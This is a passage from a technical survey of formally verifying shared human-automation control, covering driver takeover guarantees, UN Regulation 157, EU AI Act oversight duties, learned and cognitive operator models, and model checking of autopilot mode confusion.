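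The number *T* now stands for "comfortable", so the guarantee depends on choosing *T* correctly. Li and colleagues cite reaction times of 1 to 2.5 seconds, or 2 to 5 half-second steps, from a 1982 study of drivers reacting to events on the road. Someone who has been reading a phone will probably need longer, and a driver who needs 4 seconds requires *T* = 8.

### Safety against the driver's last word

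Many people would want both □(*d* > 0), meaning the car never crashes, and □(*u* = *h*), meaning the driver's command always prevails. A controller can easily satisfy either one alone. If the driver may do anything, no controller can satisfy both, because the driver can accelerate into the car ahead. Refusing to start the car doesn't help, because that violates the second requirement as soon as the driver commands the car to move.

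There are four ways out:

- *Assume something about the driver.* The requirement becomes "if the driver always brakes fully once the gap is down to the full-braking distance, then □(*d* > 0)". The driver keeps all the authority, but the proof is worthless for a driver who brakes late.
- *Limit the override.* A safety filter does this. □(*d* > 0) can then hold for every possible driver, but the driver no longer always has the last word.
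- *Accept a probability.* The driver's command always prevails, and P≥0.999(□(*d* > 0)) replaces certainty. This also needs an assumption about the driver, in the form of frequencies, because a driver who may do anything has no probabilities.
- *Guarantee safety only until the takeover.* The formula is (*d* > 0) W takeover, where W ("weak until") works like U except that the takeover need never come. The driver may override at any time, and nothing is guaranteed afterwards.

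Li and colleagues reject limits on the override because they consider it unsafe to let the automation overrule a person, especially since the environment is so hard to model fully. This objection is serious because, if a sensor reports an obstacle that isn't there, a car with a limited override may brake hard on an open motorway and the driver can't stop it. But their own choice, guaranteeing safety only until the driver takes over, leaves a driver who presses the wrong pedal unprotected. Which is worse depends on whether sensors or drivers make more dangerous mistakes, which we can't work out by logic alone.

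The "until the takeover" formula also allows an automation to hand over control a tenth of a second before impact. Prescience rules this out by requiring *T* steps of warning. But Li and colleagues assume that the driver has taken over by the end of those steps, so the guarantee doesn't extend past them if the driver is asleep.

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) is an international rule for automated lane keeping systems, which steer and control speed at up to 130 km/h on roads without pedestrians or cyclists. The driver can override the system at any time. While activated, the system must not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. If the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over, the system must carry out a "minimum risk manoeuvre", so it stays in control until somebody takes over.

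Parts of the regulation are close to formulas. A collision risk is "imminent" if braking at less than 5 m/s² can't avoid the collision. If a car is closing at 10 m/s on one that holds its speed, the risk is imminent when the gap is 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 metres or less. "Reasonably foreseeable" is much harder to turn into a formula, because someone first has to decide what a reasonable driver would foresee.

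The regulation defines "override" as driver input that takes priority *while the system is still active*, which can be read either way on whether the activated system's duties continue during an override. In May 2026 the UK proposed replacing "override" with "deactivate" in the regulation's introduction, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026). "Deactivate" fits the "until the takeover" formula better, because a driver who deactivates the system ends its authority.

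### Hard and soft requirements

Not every requirement deserves the same protection. A crash is unacceptable, but a headway slightly below the preferred 1.5 seconds is a nuisance. Guo, Andersson and Dimarogonas (2018), in *Human-in-the-Loop Mixed-Initiative Control under Temporal Tasks*, therefore split a robot's task into three parts:

φ = φ_hard ∧ φ_soft ∧ φ_temp.

The hard part of the requirements must hold whatever the operator does. The system may violate the soft part, but it incurs a penalty for doing so. The temporary part consists of tasks that the operator adds while the system is running, each with a preferred deadline.

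They limit the override to protect the hard part. The robot's velocity is its own command plus *κ* times the operator's, where *κ* is 0 within a safety distance of any forbidden region and rises to 1 across a small buffer beyond it. Within the safety distance, the robot therefore follows only its own controller, which must steer away from the region for the proof to work.

For soft requirements, the robot picks the plan that minimises travel cost plus *β* times the amount of violation. In one simulation, a delivery robot in an office was required never to enter a certain room (a hard requirement) and to avoid a certain corridor if possible (a soft one). With *β* = 30, it took a long detour. The operator then drove it through the corridor, and a learning algorithm inferred that the operator cared less about the soft requirement and lowered *β* to 16.35. If the detour adds 20 units of travel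 cost and using the corridor counts as one violation, the robot takes the detour when *β* is 30 and the corridor when *β* is 16.35. Later the operator tried to drive the robot into the forbidden room, but *κ* fell towards 0 and the robot stayed out.

This works well when operators break soft rules on purpose. But the algorithm treats every intervention as a preference, so an operator who takes the corridor by mistake also lowers *β*.

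The guarantee for hard requirements is also weaker for liveness than for safety. Guo and colleagues allow hard requirements such as "visit the charging station infinitely often", and they define the forbidden states as those from which the robot can no longer meet its hard requirements. Outside these states, the robot *can* always still reach the charger, but an operator who keeps cancelling its motion in the middle of a corridor, where *κ* = 1, can stop it from ever getting there. For liveness requirements, the controller therefore guarantees A□ E◇ charger (the charger always remains reachable) but not □◇ charger (the robot visits it infinitely often). For safety requirements, such as staying out of a room, avoiding the forbidden states is enough to meet the requirement.

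### Meaningful human control

Ethics and law place wider demands on shared control. The phrase "meaningful human control" began in debates about autonomous weapons. The central idea is that people should remain in control of automated systems and morally responsible for what those systems do. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) proposes four properties that engineers could work towards, and some of what it calls for translates surprisingly well into logic.

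Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want the system to have an explicit domain of use, covering both where it can operate and where it morally ought to. The physical limits are easy to write as a formula: □(automation active → motorway ∧ speed ≤ 130 km/h). The moral limits are harder to write, and Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues say that checking them is "not a binary check" because people disagree about morals and the boundaries stay blurred. A formula has to be true or false in each state, so someone must decide where the moral boundary lies before a model checker can help.

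People and machines should also understand the situation in compatible ways. The requirement □(driver believes automation is driving → automation is driving) rules out the most dangerous form of mode confusion. Proving it requires a model of how the driver forms beliefs from the displays, which a later section covers.

Another of their properties is that nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. The first part is a simple implication, that responsibility requires authority, and software can check it in every state. Software can check ability only partly. A handover one second before a collision gives the driver authority without the ability to use it, and the prescience criterion forbids such a handover. But a driver whose skills have faded after years of automated driving may lack the ability even with ten seconds' notice.

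People should be able to trace each action of the system back to human decisions, and those who made the decisions should have been aware of their moral responsibility. Software can check that every action has a matching log entry, but the log doesn't record whether the person behind the entry understood what they were deciding. UN Regulation 157 already requires a data recorder that shows how the driver and the system interacted.

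### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as software for selecting job applicants, while the systems are in use. Under the current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, overseers must be able, as appropriate and proportionate, to understand the system's limits, stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on it, interpret its output correctly, override or reverse that output, and stop the system.

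The duty to provide a stop is the closest to a formula. Article 14 asks for a stop button, or something similar, that brings the system to a halt "in a safe state". One version is

A□(running → E○ stop) ∧ □(stop → (safe U (halted ∧ safe))).

The overseer must be able to press stop whenever the system is running, and the system must then stay safe until it has halted safely. A car travelling at 30 m/s and braking at 8 m/s² takes at least 3.75 seconds to halt, and the automation has to keep steering during that time. The requirement must also define "safe", since a car stopped in the fast lane is not safe.

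Overriding an output is similar to regaining control of a car. Reversing one is harder, because some outputs can't be undone. The property A□(output → E◇ undone), which means that every output can later be undone, is false for any system that can send an email or reject an applicant who then takes another job. The overseer of such a system needs a chance to step in before the output takes effect.

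Article 14 also contains a rule that is almost a specification. If a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. In logic this is ¬act W (confirmed by *i* ∧ confirmed by *j*), with *i* ≠ *j*. Software can enforce everything in the rule except that the two people confirm separately. The formula is still true if the second person clicks "confirm" because the first one did.

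The law firm Mishcon de Reya notes that the Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, add that high-risk systems should, where appropriate, have built-in constraints that the system cannot override. This safety requirement must hold for every action of the automation, and engineers can verify it without a model of the operator.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. According to the National Law Review, the date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment and credit assessment, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. CADE's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union* reports that the duties for AI inside products such as machinery and lifts begin on 2 August 2028.

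Only a few of the Act's articles apply to cars, which are covered by vehicle-approval laws, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) does not list Article 14 among them. Instead, under a provision reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, new technical rules for approving vehicles must take the high-risk requirements into account. Any oversight requirement for a car with shared control will therefore probably come through vehicle rules like Regulation 157.

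The word "effectively" is the hardest to formalise. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue that overseers need to understand when to act and have the causal influence to do so. The formulas above cover the influence. Gaube and colleagues judge effectiveness by whether oversight makes harm less likely and less severe, and a system can fail that test even if its stop button and override pass every check.

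Suppose a hiring tool gets 20 of 1,000 decisions wrong. An overseer catches 80% of the errors but also overturns 5% of the correct decisions. Four of the original errors remain, and the overseer adds 49 new ones, so oversight raises the total from 20 to 53. "Fewer errors with the overseer than without" is a valid formal requirement, but checking it before the system goes into use requires a model of how often the overseer is right.

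## Models of the operator that a proof can use

Engineers have four main ways to describe an operator in a proof. They can assume the operator may do anything, write down the procedure the operator should follow, fit probabilities to recordings of real people, or simulate human thinking.

| Human model | What goes in | What comes out | Whom a proof covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted adversary | A list of the operator's controls | Every possible sequence of commands | Everyone, though often no controller meets the specification |
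| Procedure | Manuals, training material, interviews | The permitted orders of actions | Operators who follow the procedure or make only the errors that engineers added |
| Fitted probabilities | Recordings of people | The chance of each action in each situation | People and situations like those in the recordings |
| Cognitive simulation | Psychological theory and tuned parameters | Simulated actions, with their timing and the mental steps behind them | The simulated person |

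### Anything at all, or what the manual says

Modelling the operator as an unrestricted adversary requires no data about people, but it usually leaves no useful guarantee unless the automation can override the operator. Sadigh objects that people are more than disturbances to avoid, because they react to what a machine does. A car that edges towards the next lane may get an attentive driver there to slow down and make room. A car designed against an adversary that never makes room may wait forever to merge.

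Assuming that the operator follows a procedure rules out most of the behaviour an adversary could choose. Bolton and colleagues describe task models, which break an activity into smaller activities and finally into single actions, with conditions for when each may start. For example, "respond to a warning" might break down into looking up, judging the gap and pressing the brake.

A model that assumes the operator follows the procedure leaves out the many accidents in which someone departed from it. Analysts can add errors by hand or have software generate them, up to a chosen maximum, but neither method represents why the operator makes them. If the operator may skip at most two steps of a ten-step procedure, there are 1 + 10 + 45 = 56 versions to check. If the operator may skip any number of steps, there are 2^10 = 1,024.

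In a cognitive model, errors can arise without anyone adding them. Bolton and colleagues give the example of a simulated person at a cash machine whose main goal is to get cash. Once they achieve it, they may walk away and leave their card in the machine. A theorem prover found this error, then showed that it can't happen if the machine returns the card before paying out. However, cognitive models are harder to build than task models.

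### Probabilities from an hour in a simulator

In *Data-Driven Probabilistic Modeling and Verification of Human Driver Behavior* (2014), Sadigh, Driggs-Campbell and colleagues built their model from over an hour of data, recorded as several people drove four courses in a car simulator. A phone app prompted them to answer calls and texts, so the data included distracted driving. A camera tracked their wrists, elbows and shoulders, and the simulator recorded the steering angle every 30 milliseconds.

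A clustering algorithm sorted the recordings into 150 typical situations: 50 kinds of road ahead, with 3 kinds of posture for each. For every situation, the model stores how drivers steered over the next 1.2 seconds (about 32 metres at 60 mph). The researchers calculated the probability of ending in the right lane, in the left lane or off the road as the fraction of the resulting paths that ended there. They then linked such situations into a Markov chain (an MDP without choices) for a stretch of road with two bends.

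An estimate from a few dozen paths is uncertain, so Sadigh and colleagues replaced each probability with a set of possible values. The simpler kind of set is an interval, which runs from *c* · *p* to (2 − *c*) · *p* for an estimate *p* and a "confidence level" *c*. With *p* = 0.1 and *c* = 0.95, that is 0.095 to 0.105. The model checker then uses the value in each interval that makes the bad outcome most likely. Suppose a driver passes through two situations, each with an estimated 0.1 chance of leaving the road. The estimates alone give a total risk of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. The worst case is 1 − 0.895² ≈ 0.20 with *c* = 0.95, and 1 − 0.86² ≈ 0.26 with *c* = 0.6. The other kind of set, the likelihood set, contains all the probabilities that would make the recorded data reasonably likely.

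The model checker computed a higher risk of leaving the road when drivers were distracted and when an obstacle blocked their lane. Ignoring the uncertainty gave a much lower estimate, which Sadigh and colleagues consider too optimistic. They found the intervals too pessimistic and preferred the likelihood sets. The results for three drivers also reflected personal style. One often ended up in the left lane, and another hardly ever braked.

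The "confidence level" *c* measures how far the analyst trusts the data, so a 95% interval here is narrower than a 60% interval, the reverse of standard statistical usage. The interval also ignores how much data there is. For 3 paths out of 30, a standard 95% interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.27, far wider than the 0.095 to 0.105 here. If no recorded path leaves the road, the interval runs from 0 to 0, so the computed risk is zero even in the worst case. The likelihood set avoids this problem, because giving an unseen event a small probability makes the recorded data only slightly less likely.

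Sadigh and colleagues counted drivers as attentive if their posture suggested that both hands were on the wheel, so a daydreaming driver could qualify. They checked only human driving, without any automation, and did not compare the calculated risks with how often the same people left the road on new drives. The results therefore show that the method can distinguish between drivers, but not that its probabilities are accurate.

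### Simulating how a driver thinks

A cognitive architecture is software that simulates general mechanisms of thought, such as memory, vision and movement. One of them, ACT-R, works in cycles of about 50 milliseconds. In each cycle it takes in what the simulated person sees, selects a rule of the form "if this is the case, do that", and carries it out. Memories fade and some choices are random, so the simulated person can forget things and make mistakes.

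Eiras, Lahijanian and Kwiatkowska (2019), in *Correct-by-Construction Advanced Driver Assistance Systems based on a Cognitive Architecture*, converted an ACT-R driver model into a Markov chain and calculated its probability of crashing. In one scenario, the driver is travelling at 25 m/s on a two-lane road, 50 metres behind a car travelling at 15 m/s. The crash probability was 0.489 without assistance and 0.242 with a system that suggests actions and can add limited steering and acceleration.

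The simulated driver may ignore the suggestions. If *p* is the probability that the driver would change lanes without a suggestion, and *γ* is the driver's responsiveness from 0 to 1, then a suggestion to change lanes raises the probability to *γ* + (1 − *γ*)*p*. With *p* = 0.3 and *γ* = 0.5, the probability rises to 0.65.

A crash probability of 0.489 isn't credible for real drivers. Slowing down at 1 m/s² would avoid the collision, and drivers come up behind slower cars like this every day. Eiras and colleagues left validation against real data to future work. An assistance system that halves the simulated driver's risk may well help real drivers too, but the calculation can't show by how much.

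### How L* learns a driver by asking questions

Hajnorouzi and colleagues say that direct translations of ACT-R into automata are too large for today's synthesis algorithms. They instead learn a small automaton from the simulated driver's responses, using L*, an algorithm Dana Angluin published in 1987.

Suppose a driver brakes at the first two warnings in a row, then ignores further warnings until there is a quiet step. L* isn't given this rule. It can only restart the driver, feed in a sequence of "warn" and "quiet" steps, and record the responses in a table with a row for each history and a column for each continuation.

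At first, L* tests only two continuations, "quiet" and "warn". With no history, the driver carries on after "quiet" and brakes after "warn". These responses are the same after one warning. L* treats histories with the same responses as one state, so it proposes a single-state automaton, which represents a driver who brakes at every warning.

L* then has to find out whether the proposal is right, which in practice means trying random sequences. The sequence "warn, warn, warn" is a counterexample, because the driver ignores the third warning. L* adds "warn, warn" as a column, recording the response to the last step, and the rows now differ:

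| History | quiet | warn | warn, warn |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | carries on | brakes | brakes |
| warn | carries on | brakes | carries on |
| warn, warn | carries on | carries on | carries on |

There are three different rows, and every longer history has the same row as one of them (for example, "warn, quiet" matches "none"). L* therefore proposes an automaton with three states, one for each row, and this automaton is correct.

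If the random tests had never included three warnings in a row, L* would have stopped with the model in which the driver brakes at every warning. A controller that relies on repeated warnings could then pass verification but fail with the actual driver. Random tests find short counterexamples easily, but with four possible inputs, a particular sequence of ten comes up only about once in a million tries (4^10 = 1,048,576).

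Unlike recordings, L* can query the driver about situations that rarely occur on the road. But it must restart the driver thousands of times with no memory of earlier queries, and the driver must respond to the same sequence in the same way every time. Simulated drivers can meet both conditions, but real drivers remember earlier queries and may respond differently as they tire.

### From 13 states to three modes

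The simulated driver of Hajnorouzi and colleagues follows another car in a single lane and adjusts the acceleration *a* according to

Δ*a* = *k*₁ · Δ*h* + *k*₂ · (*h* − *h*\*) · Δ*t*,

where *h* is the headway, *h*\* is the headway the driver prefers, and *k*₁ and *k*₂ are constants. The driver therefore reacts both to changes in the headway and to its distance from the preferred value.

At each step, L* gave this driver one of four headway levels. It recorded the acceleration the driver chose and the mental rules behind the choice, such as "attend", "read" and "decide". The resulting automaton had 13 states and 52 transitions, one for each of the four inputs in each state.

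Hajnorouzi and colleagues then combined this automaton with models of both cars, the sensor errors and the automation. They gave the combined model to the game solver in UPPAAL, a model checker for systems with clocks. The solver derived the three-mode policy described earlier, in which the automation accepts the driver's acceleration, gives a hint to check the gap again, or brakes. Braking starts when the headway or the time to collision falls below a critical level. The automation then keeps the acceleration between −3 and −1, whatever the driver commands.

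The policy guarantees that the following car never passes the lead car before reaching its destination. This is much weaker than keeping a headway of 1.5 seconds, the paper's example threshold. A car travelling at 25 m/s one metre behind another has a headway of 0.04 seconds and still satisfies the guarantee. If the model measures both positions at the front bumper, two cars 4.5 metres long would already have collided. The thresholds determine when the automation acts, but the formulas given to the solver don't require the headway to stay above them. The requirement to reach the destination is also weak. It has the form E◇, so it is met if at least one possible run gets there.

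Even the weak guarantee depends on the driver cooperating. Suppose a driver at 25 m/s approaches a car travelling at 15 m/s. The headway drops to 1.5 seconds at a gap of 37.5 metres. If that is the critical level, the automation steps in, but if the driver keeps accelerating, the policy only reduces the acceleration to −1. Assuming this means 1 m/s² of braking, the gap would have to close by 10²/(2 × 1) = 50 metres before the speeds matched, so the car hits the one in front. The simulated driver and the lead car's fixed speed profile presumably never produce this situation, so the solver's problem did not include it.

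The learned driver was also unusually predictable for the solver, because it has exactly one response to each sequence of headways. AALpy, the software library that Hajnorouzi and colleagues used, could also learn a less predictable driver, because it supports models with probabilities. *Model Learning for Improved Trustworthiness in Autonomous Systems*, by Enkel, Jansen and colleagues, reports on a December 2023 seminar where Bernhard Aichernig described the library.

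Hajnorouzi, Rakow and colleagues had already warned in *What Level of Power Should We Give an Automation?* (2024) that synthesis "may yield unsound results" if the learned driver is incomplete. Their remedy is to run the policy with the full ACT-R driver, collect the runs that violate the requirements, feed these back to L*, and repeat. The 2025 study describes this refinement loop but did not run it. The loop would only bring the automaton closer to the simulated driver, and would not show how closely that driver resembles real people.

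### A trace that does not match the policy

The 2025 study prints seven rows from simulations of the finished system. In all of them, the following car is at least 12 units behind the lead car, as the guarantee requires, but the rows don't fit the policy.

In three rows the automation is in its normal mode, so the car should apply the acceleration the driver chooses, but it does so in only one. In another, the driver chooses −2 to slow down, but the car applies +1 and speeds up. In the third, the driver chooses 0 and the car again applies +1. The row where the automation gives a hint has a similar mismatch, with the driver choosing −3 and the car applying +1.

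Some of the other numbers are odd but may not be errors. The automation brakes at a headway of 3 but not at a headway of 2, which could be due to a short time to collision or a simulated sensor error. The following car moves backwards, from 200 to 198, between the last two rows, so the rows may come from different runs. Different runs wouldn't explain the mismatched accelerations, since both values are in the same row.

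The guarantee comes from the solver, so a faulty trace doesn't refute it. But Hajnorouzi and colleagues cite the trace as confirmation that the driver keeps full authority in normal conditions, and the trace contradicts that claim.

### Checking a human model against people

The usual way to validate a model is to hold back some of the data, predict it, and measure the errors. Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this in *ATIM* with a model based on ACT-R that predicts how long operators in a nuclear control room take to complete an action. Its predictions were off by 3.17 seconds on average. Their correlation with the measured times was 0.664, so they account for about 44% of the variation.

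A model with errors of that size may be acceptable for comparing two screen layouts, but it would be useless for modelling a driver who has 1.375 seconds to start braking. Xiao and colleagues also removed failed attempts and extreme times before fitting the model. That is reasonable for predicting typical performance, but a safety proof depends on the slowest operators and on those who fail.

A model's accuracy is hard to judge without a simple baseline. *MILE* (2025) used 10 participants aged 20 to 28 to test a model of when people step in to correct a robot. They stepped in about 30–40% of the time, so always predicting "no intervention" would be right about 60–70% of the time. The model did better than both this baseline and a neural network trained on earlier rounds.

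The structure of a model can be wrong too. *Blending Participatory Design and Artificial Awareness for Trustworthy Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) models the level of automation that people prefer with a Markov chain fitted to a user study. In a Markov chain, the next choice depends only on the present state. If someone's earlier choices also help predict the next one, the states leave out something important, such as growing trust.

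Because tests with people are slow and expensive, researchers may want to have language models play the participants. In *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (2026), 12 social scientists tried a tool for this. They found it useful for piloting a study before collecting human data, but stressed that simulated results can't replace human evidence.

Measurements can also supply an assumption for a proof. Nicola Paoletti presented one technique for this, conformal prediction, at the seminar that Enkel and colleagues report on. Suppose engineers measure how long 99 drivers take to respond to a takeover request, and sort the times from fastest to slowest. The next driver is equally likely to fall anywhere in this order, so there is at least a 95% chance that they take no longer than the 95th driver. If the 95th driver took 6 seconds, a proof that assumes a response within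 6 seconds has at least a 95% chance of applying to the next driver.

This works for any distribution of response times, but only if the next driver comes from the same population and conditions as the first 99. A driver who has grown to rely on the automation over two years may not meet that requirement.

### What remains of a proof when the model is wrong

A proof against a worst-case model holds for a real operator if the model permits everything the operator does. If the model excludes something the operator does, the proof may not hold. *Design and Validation of Learning Aware HMI For Learning-Enabled Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a check of a pilot working with automation. The checker found a failure in which a sensor was unreliable and the pilot neither agreed nor disagreed with the automation's warning. The checker would have missed this failure if the model had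 assumed that the pilot always answers.

Small errors in a probabilistic model add up. Suppose the model's probabilities are off by at most 0.01 at each decision. Over 20 decisions, the calculated crash probability can then be off by as much as 1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 0.18. A proof that the crash probability is at most 0.001 in the model would then show only that the real probability is at most about 0.18. The actual error is usually smaller because mistakes in different directions partly cancel, but a proof can't assume that they will.

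Engineers can assume that people stay within some distance of a learned model, which is less strict than trusting the model fully but stricter than allowing any behaviour. Sadigh infers drivers' values from their behaviour, then searches for failures that occur when the inferred values are wrong by up to a fixed amount. Choosing that amount also takes data, so validation is still needed.

### Mental states the automation cannot see

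The game solvers described here assume that the automation can observe the complete state, including the driver's state of mind. A solver may therefore return a strategy such as "give a hint if the driver is attentive and brake otherwise", which a real car can't follow if its sensors can't distinguish an attentive driver from an inattentive one.

Hajnorouzi and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic. Their automaton distinguishes states partly by which mental rules the simulated driver has used, which no sensor can detect in a real driver. Their final policy avoids the problem because it depends only on the headway and the time to collision. The 13 states help show that the policy is sufficient, but the automation doesn't use them to decide what to do.

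A solver can instead track every state the driver might be in, given what the automation has observed, and look for an action that is safe in all of them. This gives a strategy that a car can follow, but the model grows quickly. With 13 driver states, it can have up to 2^13 − 1 = 8,191 sets of states.

The alternative is to estimate the hidden state. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 41 people in a study that linked a vehicle to a simulation. The model describes a driver by how inaccurately they judge distances, how strongly they react to fast-approaching objects, and how long they take to act. The software tracks many hypothetical drivers with different values for these traits, and gives more weight to those whose predicted steering and braking match the real driver's.

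This model predicted more of the dangerous takeovers than versions that don't adapt to the driver, and predicted them earlier. Its estimates also correlated with eye-tracking measurements, which suggests that they reflect something real about the driver. Sun and colleagues note that two common measures of readiness, hands on the wheel and eyes on the road, are only weakly related to whether a takeover is safe. *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* (2026) also estimates the operator's behaviour during the task and allows it to change over time. Its aim is to bring the system to a target state with little effort, which is a different requirement from avoiding collisions.

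Sun and colleagues' software learns from the driver's steering and braking after a takeover, so it can't be used to check beforehand whether the driver is ready. Sadigh describes how a car can get information about the drivers around it sooner, by acting and measuring how they react. If the car moves slightly towards the next lane, an attentive driver there will probably respond and a distracted one may not. This provides more information than watching alone, but the car has to move before it has evidence of whether the other driver is paying attention.

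## Checking the automation against what the operator believes and does

Even an alert and skilled operator can do the wrong thing if they are mistaken about which mode the automation is in, a problem called mode confusion. Engineers can check for mode confusion more easily than for inattention because they already know which modes a machine has and what makes it switch. They only have to add a description of what the operator believes.

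Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, modeled the automation as one state machine and the operator's beliefs about it as another. Both machines receive the same events, and software searches for a sequence of events after which the two no longer match.

### A climb to 5,000 feet that ended at 5,500

The example comes from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. The autopilot has several pitch modes, which determine how the aircraft climbs. In vertical speed mode it climbs at a rate the pilot sets, in airspeed mode it climbs at whatever rate keeps the airspeed constant, and in hold mode it stays level. Separately, the pilot can arm altitude capture, which makes the aircraft level off at a chosen altitude. If capture is not armed, the aircraft keeps climbing.

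One crew was at 2,100 feet after a missed approach and received clearance to climb to 5,000. The captain set 5,000 feet, which armed altitude capture, and chose vertical speed mode at about 2,000 feet per minute. At 4,000 feet, the captain switched to airspeed mode. Three seconds later, the autopilot switched by itself to the pitch mode that levels the aircraft off smoothly, and this disarmed altitude capture. A tenth of a second after that, the captain turned the vertical speed wheel to about 4,000 feet per minute, which put the autopilot back in vertical speed mode. Nothing now limited the climb, and the only sign was that one display window had changed from "ALT" to blank.

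As the aircraft passed 5,000 feet, the captain said, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," and pressed the hold button. The aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet, where there might have been another aircraft in real traffic. Contrary to what the captain said, capture had armed, but the autopilot then disarmed it after a turn of the wheel that would have been harmless a second earlier.

### The autopilot and the pilot as state machines

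Two variables are enough to describe this part of the autopilot. *Pitch* is one of the four pitch modes, and *armed* is true when altitude capture is armed. A third variable, *believed*, is true when the pilot believes that the aircraft will stop at the chosen altitude. In the pilot's mental model, arming capture sets a limit that stays in place until the aircraft reaches it or the pilot cancels it. The model doesn't include the levelling mode.

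Six events can change these variables:

| Event | Autopilot | Pilot's belief |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot selects vertical speed | *pitch* becomes vertical speed | no change |
| Pilot selects airspeed | *pitch* becomes airspeed | no change |
| Pilot selects hold | *pitch* becomes hold | no change |
| Pilot presses the capture button | *armed* flips | *believed* flips |
| Aircraft nears the altitude | if *armed*, then *pitch* becomes levelling and *armed* becomes false | no change |
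| Aircraft reaches the altitude | if *armed* or levelling, then *pitch* becomes hold and *armed* becomes false | *believed* becomes false |

The invariant linking belief to machine is

□(*believed* ↔ (*armed* ∨ *pitch* = levelling)),

where ↔ means "exactly when". The pilot should expect the aircraft to stop exactly when the autopilot is set to stop it.

Rushby gave these rules to a model checker called Murφ. On a 400 MHz PC, it took 0.24 seconds to find a run that breaks the invariant:

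| Event | *pitch* | *armed* | *believed* |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | vertical speed | no | no |
| Pilot presses the capture button | vertical speed | yes | yes |
| Aircraft nears the altitude | levelling | no | yes |
| Pilot selects vertical speed | vertical speed | no | yes |

The invariant still holds after the third row, because the aircraft is levelling off, but the last event breaks it. The table shows only the steps that mattered in the simulator and omits the flaps, the throttle and the switch to airspeed mode.

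### Three repairs, two of which caused new surprises

Leveson and Palmer had already found this flaw by examining a formal specification by hand. They proposed keeping capture armed until the autopilot enters hold mode. With that change, Murφ found a different disagreement. If the pilot arms capture and then selects hold partway through the climb, the autopilot disarms capture but the pilot still believes it is armed. Leveson and Palmer's specification has the same problem. They had warned that their repair might cause other problems, but had not reported this one.

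Rushby then changed hold mode so that it only suspends capture, which becomes active again when the climb resumes. The next search found a third disagreement. The pilot arms capture, the aircraft starts levelling off, and the pilot presses the capture button again to cancel. The pilot expects to keep climbing, but the aircraft levels off.

The last repair makes the capture button do nothing while the aircraft is levelling off. With this change, Murφ found no errors in the 7 reachable states. Six of these are the vertical speed, airspeed and hold modes, each with capture armed or not. The seventh is levelling off, which occurs only with capture armed. Six events in each of seven states would make 42 steps, but the button is blocked during levelling off, so Murφ tried 41.

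This repair is less convincing than the clean result suggests. In the repaired model, a blocked press changes neither the autopilot nor the pilot's belief, which assumes the pilot notices that the button did nothing. If the pilot instead believes the press cancelled the capture, the third disagreement remains. Rushby says the best solution to this problem isn't obvious.

Another experiment added a forgetful pilot, whose belief can flip at any moment, and this caused many errors. The remedy was to add a light that is on exactly when capture is armed, and to assume that the pilot looks at it before every action. The search then finds no errors, provided the pilot's belief has to match the machine's state only immediately after the pilot acts. But in the simulated flight that inspired the example, the aircraft already had a display window that went blank when capture disarmed, and the captain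 turned the wheel a tenth of a second later. Nobody can read a display that quickly, so the assumption that the pilot looks first fails in that case.

### Why a crude mental model is enough to find errors

Rushby describes the method as refutation rather than verification because it looks for surprises without trying to prove that there are none. It can therefore use a crude model of the pilot. If the search finds a disagreement, designers can replay it on the real autopilot and ask pilots what they would have expected. If no pilot would hold the belief in question, the designers have lost only a little time, so a plausible set of beliefs, taken for example from training material, is good enough to start with.

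A search that finds nothing proves much less. The autopilot half of the model errs on the safe side because it allows events in any order, including impossible orders such as reaching an altitude before nearing it. If no run of the model breaks the invariant, no realistic run does either. But the belief half describes only one set of beliefs, so pilots with other beliefs may still be surprised. Rushby also wrote the rules only to explain the method, so it is unknown whether they match a real MD-88.

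The review by Bolton and colleagues repeats psychologist Don Norman's objection that real mental models are incomplete, unstable and without firm boundaries. This would be a serious problem for a safety proof, but it matters less when searching for errors, because a state machine can reveal a bad design without exactly matching anyone's mental model.

Testing with real pilots doesn't require a model of belief, but 22 crews can fly only a tiny fraction of the possible runs. Rushby argues from experience with computer hardware and communication protocols that searching all of a simplified model generally finds more problems than testing part of the real system. The MD-88 example supports this only weakly, because people already knew about the original flaw. The second disagreement is better evidence, because two experts had not reported it in their own repair.

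Engineers can also use the comparison to decide what a display has to show. Suppose a car's adaptive cruise control goes into standby when the driver brakes, and the display reads "cruise" both in standby and when the system is active. If the car ahead then slows, the system brakes only if it is active, so the display must distinguish the two modes. Heymann and Degani turned this reasoning into an algorithm that merges machine states the operator never needs to tell apart. *Human-Automation Interaction Design for Adaptive Cruise Control Systems of Ground Vehicles* discusses their approach to analysing and generating interfaces.

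### Checking the buttons and screens alone

Some checks don't need a model of the operator at all. Campos and Harrison sorted useful interface properties into four groups, which Bolton and colleagues describe:

- *Reachability*: the interface can get to a particular state.
- *Visibility*: an action produces visible feedback.
- *Task support*: the operator can achieve a particular goal.
- *Reliability*: the interface has other features that support safe use.

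Campos and Harrison, in *Interaction Engineering Using the IVY Tool*, applied such checks to the Graseby 9500, the syringe pump with 54 interface states mentioned earlier, which gives patients drugs over hours or days. Their model has 11 actions, nine by the user and two internal. For reachability they checked the formula

A□(state = *x* → E◇ state = *y*)

for every pair of states, including each state paired with itself, and all 2,916 formulas were true. A nurse can therefore never get permanently stuck, and a separate check showed that no state is more than five steps from the "on" state.

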